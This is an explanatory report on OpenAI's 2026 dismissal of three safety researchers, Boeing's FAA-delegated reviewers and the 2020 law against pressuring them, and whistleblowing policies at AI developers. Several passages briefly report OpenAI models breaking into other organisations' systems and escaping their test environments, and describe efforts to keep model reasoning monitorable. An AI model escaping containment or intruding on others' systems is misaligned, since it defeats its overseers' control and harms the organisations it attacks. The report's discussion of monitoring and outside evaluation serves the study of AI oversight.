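Korbak says OpenAI gave him the reason verbally, with nothing in writing and no details of what he had told METR or when. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) quotes his reply: "Talking to METR was my job." According to the letter, the investigation was unprecedented, OpenAI was still developing its internal policies during the work, and Korbak made every effort to follow the policies in place at the time.

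Wang's case is different because it didn't involve an outside organisation. According to the letter, OpenAI had given her access to the executive's inbox for recruiting. She asked the IT department to remove her access when she no longer needed it, but the department didn't. Her email program mixed the executive's messages with her own, and she opened a sensitive one by accident. She says she told the executive within minutes and asked IT again to end the access.

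Balesni says the company told him in a call that it no longer trusted him and implied that he had leaked its intellectual property, which he denies. He had been working with people at other companies on commitments to keep AI systems monitorable. Developers can currently learn much about what a model is doing from the reasoning it writes out before it acts. A company may gain an advantage over its rivals by adopting a design with less readable reasoning, so a promise to avoid such designs is more attractive if rivals make it too. The letter says that Balesni removed sensitive details before sharing documents, kept his managers informed, and discussed the work with board members and senior executives.

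Korbak and colleagues also deny being the source for a September 1 article in *The Information*, a technology news site, about concerns that a technique behind OpenAI's Astra model made the model harder to monitor. They say they do not know who the source was and had no motive to leak, because the article undermined their own efforts to get companies to agree on limits. They had also heard rumours that they had shared a memo meant for the board, but they say OpenAI never put that allegation to them.

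### OpenAI's account

OpenAI first said that the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" and had broken the trust its work depends on. Early coverage, such as Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* (2026), mentioned reports that some of the material may have gone to an outside AI safety organisation. The company later told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct involving multiple violations. It did not link the dismissals to METR or to the Hugging Face incident.

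On October 9 OpenAI publicly answered the letter. It said an investigation had found violations of "clear policies" and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The company also said that the three had broken its policies more than once and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group, according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). That wording suggests contact with the group was part of the problem, but not all of it.

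OpenAI also gave NPR an internal memo in which an unnamed research leader wrote that the company does not dismiss people for raising concerns. The research leader "strongly" agreed with the letter's recommendations that OpenAI keep its promise to embed outside auditors, preserve its ability to monitor its models, and support open discussion between its researchers and outside safety organisations.

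Some of the evidence favours OpenAI. It invited METR in, let the team return twice, and gave it more data each time, which would be odd for a company determined to avoid outside scrutiny. Speaking out did not generally lead to dismissal either. In July, 394 OpenAI employees signed a public petition calling for slower AI development, and most of them evidently kept their jobs. A company can also welcome an investigation and still have good grounds to dismiss an employee who gave the investigators something they should not have seen.

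In the researchers' favour, they signed detailed accounts and sent the letter to people who could check parts of it. The board could easily have found out, for example, whether any of its members had known of Balesni's work. OpenAI's account is much less specific. The researchers present three separate complaints, which OpenAI describes as a single kind of misconduct. But the researchers have an obvious interest in defending their reputations, as OpenAI does in defending its decision.

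### What neither side has documented

OpenAI has not said publicly what information it believes the dismissed researchers mishandled, who received it or which rule they broke. The researchers have published their account but not the messages, approvals and IT requests that would support it. METR presumably knows what Korbak sent it, but declined to comment to NPR.

Wang's account would be the easiest to check. The letter describes one accidental click, while OpenAI says all three broke its policies more than once. The email system's logs should record how many of the executive's messages Wang opened, and the IT department should have her requests to end the access. OpenAI could let someone independent compare these records with her account without revealing the contents of any email.

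Korbak's case is harder because it depends on what he had permission to say. OpenAI clearly authorised contact with METR. In its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the company says it worked with METR and Redwood on the assessment and used the results in its own analysis. Judging his case would therefore require both a log of his messages and the rules in force when he sent each one, and the letter suggests that some of those rules were still being written.

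### Two earlier dismissals at OpenAI

In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive who had opposed a plan to let ChatGPT produce erotica. The radio station KFGO, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI accused her of sexual discrimination against a male colleague, which she called "absolutely false". Her case is more closely related to release deadlines than the October dismissals are, because she had objected to a particular launch, whereas the three researchers do not connect their dismissals to a launch date in their letter.

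In January, OpenAI gave a specific reason unrelated to the launch. Those of her former colleagues who believe it have no reason to think that opposing a product is dangerous, but any who don't may conclude that OpenAI will find an unrelated charge against anyone who gets in its way. In October, the stated reason was close to the researchers' ordinary work, so it could worry even colleagues who believed it, because they would still have to work out what rule Korbak had broken while talking to METR.

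OpenAI had faced a similar dispute in 2024, when it dismissed the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, officially over a memo he had shared with people outside the company. In a podcast interview, Aschenbrenner said he had also written a memo criticising OpenAI's cybersecurity and had refused to sign a staff letter calling on the board to resign. *OpenAI 8 The Right to Warn*, which summarises the interview, notes that this was only his side and that OpenAI had not responded more than a week later. The case can't show that the company uses information rules as a pretext, but it does show that staff were already arguing about what they could share with outside researchers before METR arrived.

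### Why outside review conflicts with confidentiality

EconoTimes' *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Amid Dispute Over Outside Audits* (2026) describes the October dispute as being about how staff may work with outside evaluators. Evaluators can't do much with records that nobody explains. METR learned only on its second visit that OpenAI had chosen the first 285 transcripts by searching for signs of intrusion, a method that could miss agents whose part in the incident was less obvious. The METR team talked in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers, and it relied on an OpenAI researcher to help examine about 18.8 million entries that it did not hold itself. Nearly everything these employees told METR was presumably confidential, since the incident was still under investigation.

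Suppose an evaluator asks why a set of records has a gap of several hours, and the reason is that engineers had moved the computers to an unannounced model. If the company's contact explains this, they reveal that the model exists. If they say only that there was a technical reason, the evaluator can't judge whether the gap matters. The contact could ask the legal department, but if the answer takes three days and the visit lasts two, the effect is the same as a refusal. A short review window therefore makes a vague rule more dangerous for the employee, who has to decide on the spot whether to help the evaluator or protect themselves.

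A rule against sharing sensitive information without approval is clear when a journalist phones an employee. It is much less clear when a manager has told the employee to help an investigator, because that instruction may or may not count as approval to share each fact the investigator needs. OpenAI's reference to "clear policies" and the researchers' complaint about unclear ones may both be accurate if OpenAI had a firm general rule but had not decided how it applied to METR.

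What an employee can safely say then depends on how tolerant managers are, which can change without notice. The article in *The Information* appeared a month before the dismissals, and a leak like that would give almost any company a reason to look more closely at who was talking to whom. Nobody has shown that OpenAI did this, but the letter includes a complaint that conduct the researchers considered normal one month became grounds for dismissal the next.

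OpenAI has real secrets to protect. The design of an unreleased model is very valuable to competitors, and an executive's inbox may contain salaries, medical details or legal advice. METR itself left some search terms out of its report because they named outside services that nobody had publicly connected to the incident. Enforcing confidentiality can also help outside review, because a company that can't trust its staff to respect the limits of one investigation will be slower to agree to the next.

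A better rule would specify in advance what the contact may share freely, such as how the company selected a set of records, and what they may never share, such as the design of an unreleased model. For everything in between, it would name a person who can decide within an hour or two and require a record of the decision. This would protect employees who follow the rule and give the company much stronger grounds for action against those who don't. Korbak and colleagues ask OpenAI for something similar, urging it to set out how employees may work with external safety organisations.

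Clear rules are not enough, though. A company could write a clear rule that forbids staff to tell evaluators anything beyond a prepared script, and the evaluators would learn less. So evaluators also need a say in what the contact may share, preferably before the investigation starts, while they can still decline the work.

### How an unexplained dismissal silences colleagues

People who see a colleague dismissed try to work out what not to do. A specific reason, such as selling documents to a competitor, teaches them a narrow lesson that does no harm to safety. But if the company says only that the colleague mishandled information, they may avoid anything that resembles what the colleague did. At OpenAI, this could include answering an evaluator's follow-up questions, discussing safety commitments with a researcher at another company, or reporting their own mistake with an email. Wang says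 she reported hers within minutes, so a colleague who believes her might decide not to report a similar mistake.

This can happen even if OpenAI was right to dismiss all three, because their colleagues can't see the evidence. It also takes very little suspicion. Suppose an employee thinks there is a 95% chance that the three committed serious misconduct, and a 5% chance that the real cause was being too frank with METR. A frank answer to METR may help the public, but it brings the employee almost no benefit and could lose them their job. Many people would give a shorter answer at those odds. A similar problem arose at GlobalLogic, where some raters linked unexplained layoffs to their complaints.

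OpenAI's denial can't do much to reassure staff, because a company that had dismissed people for speaking out would very probably deny it too. Staff who suspect that asking questions is risky may not ask for more detail. According to the letter, rumours were spreading within days because staff had so little information.

Employers often have good reasons to say little in public about a dismissal, including the privacy of the people involved and the risk of a lawsuit. These are weaker reasons to withhold an explanation from the dismissed employee. If Korbak's account is right, OpenAI did not give him a written explanation that he could answer or show to others. Balesni invited the company to send the three researchers its specific concerns and predicted that it would not.

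OpenAI could reassure its staff without publishing any secrets by letting one of the oversight bodies that received the letter examine the investigation file, hear from the researchers, and tell employees whether the evidence supported dismissal. Staff would have to trust that body, which may be difficult if management chose its members. Still, a finding from people who had seen both sides' evidence would be much more useful than another company statement. A court would apply separate legal tests to decide whether any of the dismissals was retaliation.

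There is little direct evidence so far that OpenAI's staff have become more cautious. The claim comes from the letter and the researchers' posts, in which Wang warned colleagues that they "could be next". The three had recently left and knew their colleagues well, but they were also campaigning on their own behalf. David Robinson resigned in the same period in protest at the pace and culture at OpenAI, so his resignation doesn't confirm that staff are afraid to speak.

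Outside evaluators may be the first to notice if OpenAI's employees become less open. Korbak and colleagues feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a reason to end its work with METR or give auditors much less access. OpenAI said it still intended to bring evaluators in. The four assessors it signed up in November will depend on employees to explain what they are looking at. METR described the researchers it met in August as forthcoming and collaborative. If staff send the new assessors' routine questions to the legal department, or nobody wants to be the technical contact, that would be fairly good evidence that the dismissals have made people more guarded.

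## Boeing's in-house safety reviewers and the law against pressuring them

The three researchers whom OpenAI dismissed answered only to OpenAI. More than 1,000 Boeing employees also check the company's aircraft on behalf of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator. Boeing pays them, but since December 2020, a Boeing supervisor who threatens one of them over these checks breaks the law, even if nobody loses a job. Congress passed the ban after two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX killed 346 people.

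### How Boeing employees certify Boeing's aircraft

Every new airliner needs an airworthiness certificate, which confirms that it matches an approved design and is safe to fly. The FAA doesn't have enough staff to do all the safety reviews itself, according to Stars and Stripes (2021), so it delegates much of the work to the manufacturers. This arrangement is called Organization Designation Authorization (ODA), and Boeing has taken part since 2009. Boeing's "ODA unit" is a group of its own staff who approve designs, witness tests and inspect aircraft for the FAA.

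Suppose one Boeing engineer designs a fuel-line bracket, and another, from Boeing's in-house review unit, decides whether it meets the FAA's rules. When making that decision, the second engineer is "legally distinct from" Boeing and must act independently of it, according to the FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes*, a 2024 report by an expert panel. But the second engineer's raises, assignments and job security still depend on Boeing.

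Boeing's in-house reviewers know the aircraft from their daily work, and they are already in the factory when a problem appears. In-house testers at AI developers have much the same advantages.

### What Boeing's reviewers said in 2016

In November 2016, at the height of 737 MAX certification, Boeing surveyed members of its unit about "undue pressure", the aviation industry's term for improper attempts to influence a reviewer. More than 520 took part. A whistleblower later gave the results to Congress, and they appear in the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020).

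Of those who responded, 39% believed they had experienced undue pressure, and 80% of that group had encountered it in more than one situation. If all 520 answered the question, those figures represent about 200 and 160 people. DeFazio and Larsen, the Democrats who led the investigation, reported that 29% were concerned about the consequences of reporting undue pressure. In their comments, reviewers mentioned heavy workloads, schedule pressure and the confusion of having two roles.

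Dennis Muilenburg, then Boeing's chief executive, told the committee that 97% of employees in the survey understood how to report undue pressure. If both percentages cover the same people, at least 26% knew how to report pressure and worried about doing so. The 97% figure would be reassuring if reviewers kept quiet because they didn't know the procedure. Muilenburg also said that competitive pressure never took priority over safety.

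The committee's Democratic staff wrote the report, which harshly criticizes Boeing, but the percentages come from Boeing's own presentation. The percentages' main weakness is that they measure perceptions, so an impatient email and a threat may count the same. They also don't show that pressure on a reviewer caused either crash.

### A case in South Carolina

In August 2020 the FAA proposed $1.25 million in penalties against Boeing for alleged undue pressure on reviewers at its 787 factory in South Carolina. The FAA said managers had pressed reviewers to inspect an aircraft that was not ready, harassed them to work faster and threatened to replace them, according to Claims Journal's *FAA Proposes Fine of $1.25M on Boeing for Pressuring Workers* (2020). After a manager in the unit reported undue pressure, Boeing declined to interview that manager for a promotion, which the FAA alleged was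 retaliation.

Boeing agreed in February 2021 to pay $1.21 million to settle the two cases, according to the FAA. The FAA's *2021 Signed Interference Settlement Agreement* (2022) records that the agency dropped the retaliation allegation after looking further into "the adequacy of the evidence" and reduced the penalty by $33,333. It is hard to prove why an employer didn't interview someone, because there can be many reasons, but a threat during an inspection has a date and perhaps witnesses. This is a good practical reason to ban the pressure itself and not only the punishment that may follow.

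### What the 2020 Act forbids

The Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which became law on December 27, 2020, prohibits supervisors at manufacturers of large aircraft from interfering with a reviewer's work for the FAA. The statute, reproduced in Justia's *Interference with the duties of organization designation authorization unit members* (2020), defines two kinds of interference. The first is "blatant or egregious statements or behavior, such as harassment, beratement, or threats", if a reasonable person would conclude that they were meant to influence the reviewer improperly. The second is the presence of outside duties that conflict with the reviewer's FAA work, even without bad intent.

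A supervisor commits the offence as soon as they threaten a reviewer. The FAA doesn't have to show that the reviewer gave in, that the aircraft was unsafe or that anyone lost pay. The threats that the FAA alleged in South Carolina would probably qualify. A manager who politely asks every hour whether the paperwork is ready probably doesn't commit an offence, because the conduct must be "blatant or egregious".

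A tight schedule isn't interference either, so the Act protects reviewers' freedom to object much better than it protects their time. Workload counts only if it comes from duties outside the unit, so this section doesn't protect a reviewer who has twice as many FAA inspections as they can do properly. Yet Boeing's reviewers had named high workload as one of the causes of pressure in 2016.

A reviewer who experiences interference must promptly report it to an office the company designates. The office must investigate and send the FAA the report, its findings and a description of any action the company took. Compulsory reporting helps the reviewer, who can tell an angry manager that the law required the report. But the employer hears about the complaint before the FAA does, and it investigates itself.

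Under a companion section, published on GovInfo, neither the company nor the FAA may forbid a reviewer to communicate with FAA staff. The FAA must also assign advisers to keep in regular contact with the reviewers who judge whether a design complies, so a Boeing reviewer should know someone at the FAA before anything goes wrong. No such law covered Korbak's contact with METR.

Since January 2022, the Act has also required manufacturers to submit each new candidate for reviewer to the FAA, which sets minimum qualifications and has 30 days to approve or reject the person. The FAA can withdraw its approval at any time, and it cannot let the company approve its own candidates, according to the text in GovInfo. This makes it harder to fill the unit with lenient people. However, that section doesn't require a company to get the FAA's consent before removing a reviewer, so a manager may still be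 able to remove a strict one.

Supervisors who interfere face a civil penalty for each violation. The FAA also keeps its other powers to act against the company.

### First signs after the Act

*Boeing employees' safety independence is under scrutiny by FAA* (Levin) reports that the FAA asked some of Boeing's reviewers about their independence between May and July 2021, and 35% raised conflicts of interest or a lack of independence. Some described managers "shopping" for a cooperative inspector (Suid-Kaap Forum, 2021). The new ban on pressuring reviewers would do little to stop this, because a manager who can choose the reviewer doesn't need to threaten anyone.

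The percentage is weak evidence. The FAA spoke to 32 of about 1,400 reviewers, according to Fox Business' *FAA to review Boeing employee reports of pressure over safety issues*, so 35% is only 11 people. Even if the FAA had picked the 32 at random, the true share could have been anywhere from about 20% to 50%, which is too wide a range to show whether pressure had risen or fallen since 2016. The Act was also only a few months old, and the FAA had not yet begun approving new reviewers by name.

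The FAA planned an anonymous survey of all 1,400 reviewers. Boeing supported the plan and reminded managers that they had to respect the unit's independence. Boeing later had about 20 initiatives under way to improve the unit, according to Aviation Week's *Survey Highlights Issues Within Boeing’s Delegated Workforce*. A Boeing official conceded that the company had not done enough to tell reviewers what happened after someone raised a concern. Reviewers have little reason to risk making a complaint if they never hear that one led to a correction.

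### The 2024 expert panel

The Act also ordered an outside review, which was a much better test. Congress specified a panel of 24 independent experts and representatives of NASA, the FAA, unions, airlines and other manufacturers, and required at least 18 of them to endorse each recommendation. The panel worked from March 2023 to February 2024. It read more than 4,000 pages of Boeing documents, studied seven surveys and held over 250 interviews.

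By then Boeing had separated the unit's administration from the company's design engineers and business units and appointed an ombudsperson to advise reviewers. The panel found that the reorganisation had reduced the opportunities for interference and retaliation, but that some remained, particularly in decisions about salary and who would be furloughed first.

Part of the problem was that, despite the reorganisation, some engineers in the unit had little or no contact with their new supervisors and still reported to the old ones. A reviewer's company supervisor, who had authority over the reviewer's pay and career, also took part in the annual audit of the reviewer's work for the FAA. A supervisor who resented a reviewer's refusal could therefore express that resentment in an assessment that looked routine.

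Some reviewers told the panel that their leaders' behaviour had changed, or that they had received new assignments they hadn't asked for. Some employees said they didn't get an expected raise after they brought up safety concerns, according to ArcaMax's *Boeing workers still scared to raise safety concerns, say FAA-appointed experts*. Boeing replied that it strictly prohibits retaliation. The treatment the workers described doesn't resemble harassment or threats, so the 2020 ban would be hard to apply to it, even if a manager meant it as a warning.

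The reporting channels had weaknesses too. Managers who set pay and handled discipline could also be responsible for investigating safety reports, including reports from their own part of the company. Employees doubted that Boeing's online reporting system was anonymous and preferred to report concerns to their managers. The panel could not verify that anyone systematically recorded and resolved those concerns.

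The FAA had also undermined reviewers. Its staff described cases in which FAA managers had reached agreements with Boeing that overruled both a reviewer and the FAA's oversight team, without consulting either. A reviewer who resists pressure from an employer and is then overruled by FAA managers has little reason to resist again. The panel recommended that FAA managers consult the oversight team before deciding any disputed question.

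These findings rest mainly on interviews, and the panel did not estimate how common retaliation was. Some interviewees said Boeing's lawyers had briefed them beforehand, which may have made them more guarded. The panel also asked Boeing for measurements of whether its reforms of the unit were working, but Boeing provided none. The panel's evidence is enough to show that reviewers still had reasons to fear retaliation, but not how much the Act had helped.

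Boeing said it had taken important steps but that "there is more work to do" (ABC 17 News, *Aviation safety panel finds Boeing culture included safety ‘gaps,’ fear of retaliation*). The FAA announced that it agreed with all 53 of the panel's recommendations, 44 of which were for Boeing alone (FAA, *Review Panel’s Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)*, 2024).

### The 2025 penalty

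The kind of pressure Congress had tried to stop happened again while the panel was working. In September 2025 the FAA proposed fining Boeing $3,139,319 for violations between September 2023 and February 2024. It found that a Boeing employee outside the unit had pressed a reviewer to sign off on a 737 MAX so the company could meet its delivery schedule. The reviewer had already determined that the aircraft did not meet the applicable standards.

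This reviewer found a fault and made an independent decision, as intended. But someone still tried to change that decision despite the threat of a penalty, more than two years after the ban took effect.

The FAA described the person who applied the pressure only as an employee outside the unit. The 2020 ban on individuals applying such pressure covers only supervisors. If the person was not one, the FAA would have had to rely on Boeing's own duty to protect its reviewers from interference. That is a significant gap in the ban, because a colleague with a delivery target can be as insistent as a manager.

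The fine was the maximum the law allowed. Only part of it was for the pressure on the reviewer. The rest was for hundreds of quality violations and for presenting two aircraft for certificates when they were not airworthy. Some of the violations related to an accident in January 2024, when a panel covering an unused exit blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight. Boeing said it regretted the accident and had put a safety and quality plan in place under FAA oversight, Firstpost reported. It also promised to keep strengthening its safety culture, according to Insurance Journal's *Boeing Faces $3.1 Million in Fines for Safety Violations* (2025).

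Boeing paid the $3.1 million fine in full in January 2026, but the payment became public only in September, according to *Boeing Pays $3.1 Million FAA Fine Over Safety Violations* (Wood, 2026). Senator Richard Blumenthal had criticised such fines as a cost of doing business that Boeing could easily absorb, according to *波音今年已向FAA支付310万美元罚款，涉及多项安全违规* (金融界, 2026). The arithmetic supports him, because if a company expects the regulator to catch one offence in five, a $3 million fine costs it an average of $600,000 per offence. A late delivery or a postponed launch can easily cost more than that.

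The FAA has stronger sanctions than fines. After the Alaska Airlines accident, it capped production of the 737 MAX at 38 aircraft a month, a limit it raised in October 2025. It can also take back the power to issue airworthiness certificates, which makes Boeing wait for the FAA's own inspectors. A manager who presses a reviewer to save two days may therefore delay the company by much longer.

In July 2026 the FAA let Boeing resume issuing the certificates for all its 737 MAX and 787 aircraft, after what it called months of data and safety reviews. The FAA cited consistently stable production quality, which doesn't show whether reviewers feel free to refuse. The best way to find out would be to send the 2016 survey's questions to every reviewer and publish the results.

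### What AI companies lack

Four features of Boeing's arrangement protect its reviewers, and a regulator would need new legal powers to reproduce them for AI.

| Feature | Boeing's reviewers | In-house testers at AI developers | What a regulator would need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named reviewers | The FAA approves each new one | The developer chooses them | A register, minimum qualifications and a say in removals |
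| A duty outside the company | They act for the FAA and may always talk to its staff | They answer to their employer | A law that makes certain safety findings on the regulator's behalf, and a protected line to its staff |
| A ban on pressure | Supervisors may not threaten them or give them conflicting duties | Mostly company policy, since whistleblower laws mainly address retaliation | An offence that also covers colleagues, pay and assignments |
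| An outside enforcer | The FAA can fine Boeing and withhold certificates | Evaluators depend on access that the developer grants | Power to inspect records, impose fines and hold back a release |

These features depend on one another. Reviewers' right to talk to the regulator is of little use if the regulator can't act on what they report, and a ban on pressuring them is weaker if the company can replace them whenever it likes.

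They also depend on standards that the company doesn't write. The reviewer in the 2025 case could refuse to sign because the aircraft didn't meet the applicable standards. A tester who finds that a model gives dangerous advice in 3% of attempts has much less to rely on. The developer may have set a threshold in its safety policy, but it can revise that policy, and a manager can always argue that 3% is acceptable. An AI regulator would have to define at least a few findings that block a release before it could expect reviewers to enforce them.

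The FAA delegates reviews because it is short of staff, but it still needs its own experts to advise reviewers and recognize when a company's argument is wrong. The panel heard that experienced people were leaving both Boeing's unit and the FAA offices that oversee it. An AI regulator would have to compete with developers for a small group of specialists. Without them, it would have to take the developer's word on most technical questions.

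The expert panel's access to evidence is easier to copy. Congress gave the panel the power to enter Boeing's premises, read unredacted records and interview employees. METR had no such powers at OpenAI. Boeing could mark a record as a trade secret, but the marking was not conclusive. The panel's members also signed non-disclosure agreements with Boeing and the FAA, which kept proprietary information out of the published report.

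Delegation also risks making the regulator dependent on the company it supervises. The House committee blamed the 737 MAX crashes partly on "regulatory capture", meaning the FAA had become too deferential to Boeing. An AI regulator that let developers' staff certify their own models could end up in the same position, especially if it had never learned to do the tests itself. Starting with its own inspectors and delegating routine checks later would be safer.

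A more modest law could require each developer to name the people who sign the safety findings in a system card and to let them speak to a government office. It could also ban anyone at the company from pressing them to change a finding. The regulator would not have to approve every release. But a developer could obey this law and still give its testers only three days to do their work, unless the law also barred release until they had signed.

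## Reporting channels and stop authority inside AI companies

What happens to a reviewer's warning at an AI developer depends mostly on the company's own rules, whereas a Boeing supervisor who threatens a reviewer risks a fine from the regulator. When a launch is close, the rules that matter most cover where reviewers can take a concern their manager has dismissed and who can stop the launch. OpenAI has published more of its rules than its rivals, and it added several in autumn 2026, after its models broke into other organisations' systems.

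### Warnings about Bard and Bing

In early 2023 Google was hurrying to launch Bard, its answer to ChatGPT. In April, Bloomberg reported that members of Google's AI governance team had submitted a risk evaluation concluding that Bard was not ready and could cause harm. According to the report, Jen Gennai, who led the team, overruled them. Google soon opened Bard to the public as an "experiment". Gennai told Bloomberg that she had not made the decision alone. She said she had added to the reviewers' list of risks and passed it to senior leaders in product, research and business, who approved a limited launch. In both accounts the reviewers could only advise, and in Gennai's, some of the people who weighed their advice were responsible for the product.

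Microsoft and OpenAI had a joint safety board that was supposed to review new models before their release. In late 2022, Microsoft tested an early form of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine in India without the board's approval. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, described the test to the *New York Times* in June 2024. Microsoft at first denied that the test had used an OpenAI model, but later confirmed that it had.

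A confidential hotline might have alerted the board to the Indian test, but would have made little difference at Google, where the people in charge had already heard the concern and decided to go ahead.

*Ethics Suppression in AI Development* (Frimpong, 2026) compares Google, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft. It defines "ethics suppression" as oversight that formally exists but has little practical effect on decisions. The causes it lists include shorter development cycles, which leave less time for safety checks, and review teams that can only advise. Ethics suppression can occur without any intent to deceive, unlike "ethics washing", in which a company adopts principles mainly for show. The study draws on public documents and reports, so it can describe the pattern but can't show how common it is.

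### Exit agreements and the "Right to Warn"

Until May 2024, OpenAI required departing employees to sign a non-disparagement agreement if they wanted to keep their vested equity, the shares or options they had already earned, according to The Information. Someone leaving with $2 million in vested equity would have had to give it up to remain free to criticise the company. The agreements silenced people just when they no longer had a job to lose. After the policy became public, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, backed down and the company removed it.

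In June 2024 more than a dozen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, about half of them anonymous, published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". According to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call*, they asked AI companies to support a culture of open criticism and not to retaliate against people who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed. OpenAI replied that it already had an anonymous hotline and a Safety and Security Committee of board members and safety leaders.

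OpenAI had opened the hotline that April, according to the web page that introduces its *Raising Concerns Policy*. In October 2024 the company became the first leading AI developer to publish its whistleblowing policy, and in January 2026 it replaced the original three-page version with a 13-page one.

OpenAI has met some of the letter's demands. Staff can report anonymously and can go to a government agency without telling the company first. The demand about public warnings is still largely unmet. Only an appendix for the European Union mentions protection for people who go to the media or a civil society group, and only in limited cases, such as when nobody acted on an earlier report in time or the danger is imminent. An OpenAI researcher in Dublin therefore has something like the right the letter asked for, but the company has promised nothing comparable to a colleague in San Francisco.

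### How OpenAI handles a concern

OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) covers employees, interns, contractors and anyone else who provides services to the company. Contractors are supposed to raise concerns with their own employer first, unless the concern involves OpenAI staff or is an emergency. This could be a weak route for a contract rater, because the rater's employer may not want to annoy its client. It was a weak route for Ricardo Levario at GlobalLogic.

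OpenAI treats misconduct and AI safety concerns differently. Misconduct means breaking the law or company policy, such as through fraud, harassment or leaking. An employee can report it to a manager, HR, the legal department, the Compliance team or the anonymous Integrity Line. OpenAI aims to acknowledge the report within two business days, checks whether the investigator has a conflict of interest, and normally gives an update within 30 days. After some investigations, including those into retaliation, it may contact the employee again 30 to 45 days later to ask whether anyone has retaliated.

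At OpenAI, a safety concern is a good-faith belief that the company's technology could harm people. Examples include gaps in testing or launch processes. OpenAI prefers staff to discuss such concerns in their normal work, but they can take one to Compliance or the Integrity Line at any time. Compliance then consults experts on the subject. It may conclude that the right people are already making the decision, or pass the concern to senior leaders, the Safety Advisory Group or the board's Safety and Security Committee.

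This process is meant to check that the right people are deciding with enough information. OpenAI states that it is not a formal investigation. The employee is told when the review is over, but the two-day and 30-day deadlines are listed only for misconduct reports.

This difference matters when a release is close. Suppose a tester has had three days with a new model and believes it needs two more weeks of testing. The complaint is about a gap in the launch process, so unless someone has intentionally broken a policy, it counts as a safety concern, and the policy sets no deadline for answering it. Even the 30-day limit would be too long if the launch were ten days away. The policy also doesn't require OpenAI to hold a launch while Compliance considers a concern about it. A deadline tied to the release, such as an answer at least two days before launch, would be more useful to the tester than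 a fixed number of days.

OpenAI's definition of retaliation includes dismissal and demotion, but also reducing someone's responsibilities or deliberately isolating them, which covers some of the subtle penalties that Boeing's reviewers described. It excludes "honest feedback or performance management", so a manager who gives a critic a poor rating can say the rating was honest. Checking that claim would require comparing the rating with the employee's earlier ones and with those of colleagues who hadn't complained.

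Staff may report externally to public authorities, including regulators, law enforcement and Congress. A private evaluator such as METR is not a public authority, and the same policy lists unauthorised disclosure to third parties as misconduct. Staff who work with evaluators therefore have to guess which disclosures are allowed. This problem became prominent when OpenAI dismissed three researchers in October.

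A reviewer can also take a concern through the proper channel to people with the power to act on it and still have the release date take priority. *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (The Straits Times, September 2026), a reprint of a *New York Times* investigation, described two employees who had emailed top executives months before OpenAI's models escaped their test environments. Executives told them that tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so the models could be released on time. OpenAI says it is committed to safety and acts promptly on the problems people report.

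### What outside raters found

The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that supports whistleblowers in the industry, had assessed OpenAI's older policy and sent the company its criticisms. In *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), AIWI judged that the new version significantly or partly addressed eight of its 13 recommendations. The main improvement was putting Compliance in charge of reports. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* had pointed out that the earlier channels ran through the legal team, which would also have to defend the company against the person reporting.

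It isn't clear how independent Compliance is of the executives whose decisions it may have to question. Employees who disagree with the outcome have no stated right to appeal, even to the board committee. AIWI also warns that staff may be unable to enforce the ban on retaliation in court beyond what the law already provides, because most American technology companies reserve the right to dismiss people at will.

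Comparing OpenAI with its rivals is difficult because most of them have not published their whistleblowing policies. According to AIWI, by January 2026 Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published none, and Anthropic had published one only for breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards it requires as its models become more capable. When the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, asked companies about their internal rules, Anthropic and xAI both said they had a policy but kept it private (*Whistleblowing policies*, 2025).

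The table combines OpenAI's current policy with these outside assessments. The scores out of ten come from the Future of Life Institute's *Whistleblowing Policy Quality Analysis* (November 2025), so OpenAI's scores refer to its older policy. A dash means the company had not published that term in a general policy by January 2026.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
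| Who may report | Staff, contractors and other service providers (score 3) | Score 10 | Score 10 | Score 2 | Score 2 |
| To whom | Managers, Compliance, the Integrity Line and others | Three internal channels for safety concerns | — | — | — |
| Anonymous reports | Yes | Yes, for breaches of its scaling policy | — | — | — |
| Deadline for a reply | 2 business days, then 30 days, for misconduct only | — | — | — | — |
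| Protection from retaliation | Forbidden, and offenders may lose their jobs | Described in a survey answer | — | — | — |
| Reports to outside bodies | Any public authority, without notice (score 10) | Score 10 | Score 10 | Score 5 | Score 3 |
| Published figures on use | None | None | None | None | None |
| Overall score | 4.8 | 4.7 | 4.9 | 2.2 | 1.0 |

Anthropic told the Future of Life Institute whom its whistleblowing policy covers, how it protects their confidentiality, and what its rules are on external reporting and retaliation, according to the institute's *Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025). In the October 2024 version of its scaling policy, Anthropic also promised that staff could anonymously report breaches to the executive in charge of the policy, and that non-disparagement clauses would not stop anyone from raising safety concerns.

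AIWI considers it unlikely that companies with unpublished policies have stronger systems than OpenAI. The institute's scores don't really support this. Google and Anthropic lost points for secrecy but scored about the same as OpenAI overall because they did better in other areas. For example, both scored ten for the range of people they protect, while OpenAI scored three. That three may partly reflect OpenAI's treatment of former employees, whom its new policy still mentions only in the European appendix.

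Secrecy still does practical harm. Reviewers need to know the rules before they decide whether to report, or whether to take the job in the first place. Outsiders also can't hold a company to a promise they haven't seen. When AIWI campaigned for publication, one company, which The Information doesn't name, sent it a cease-and-desist letter.

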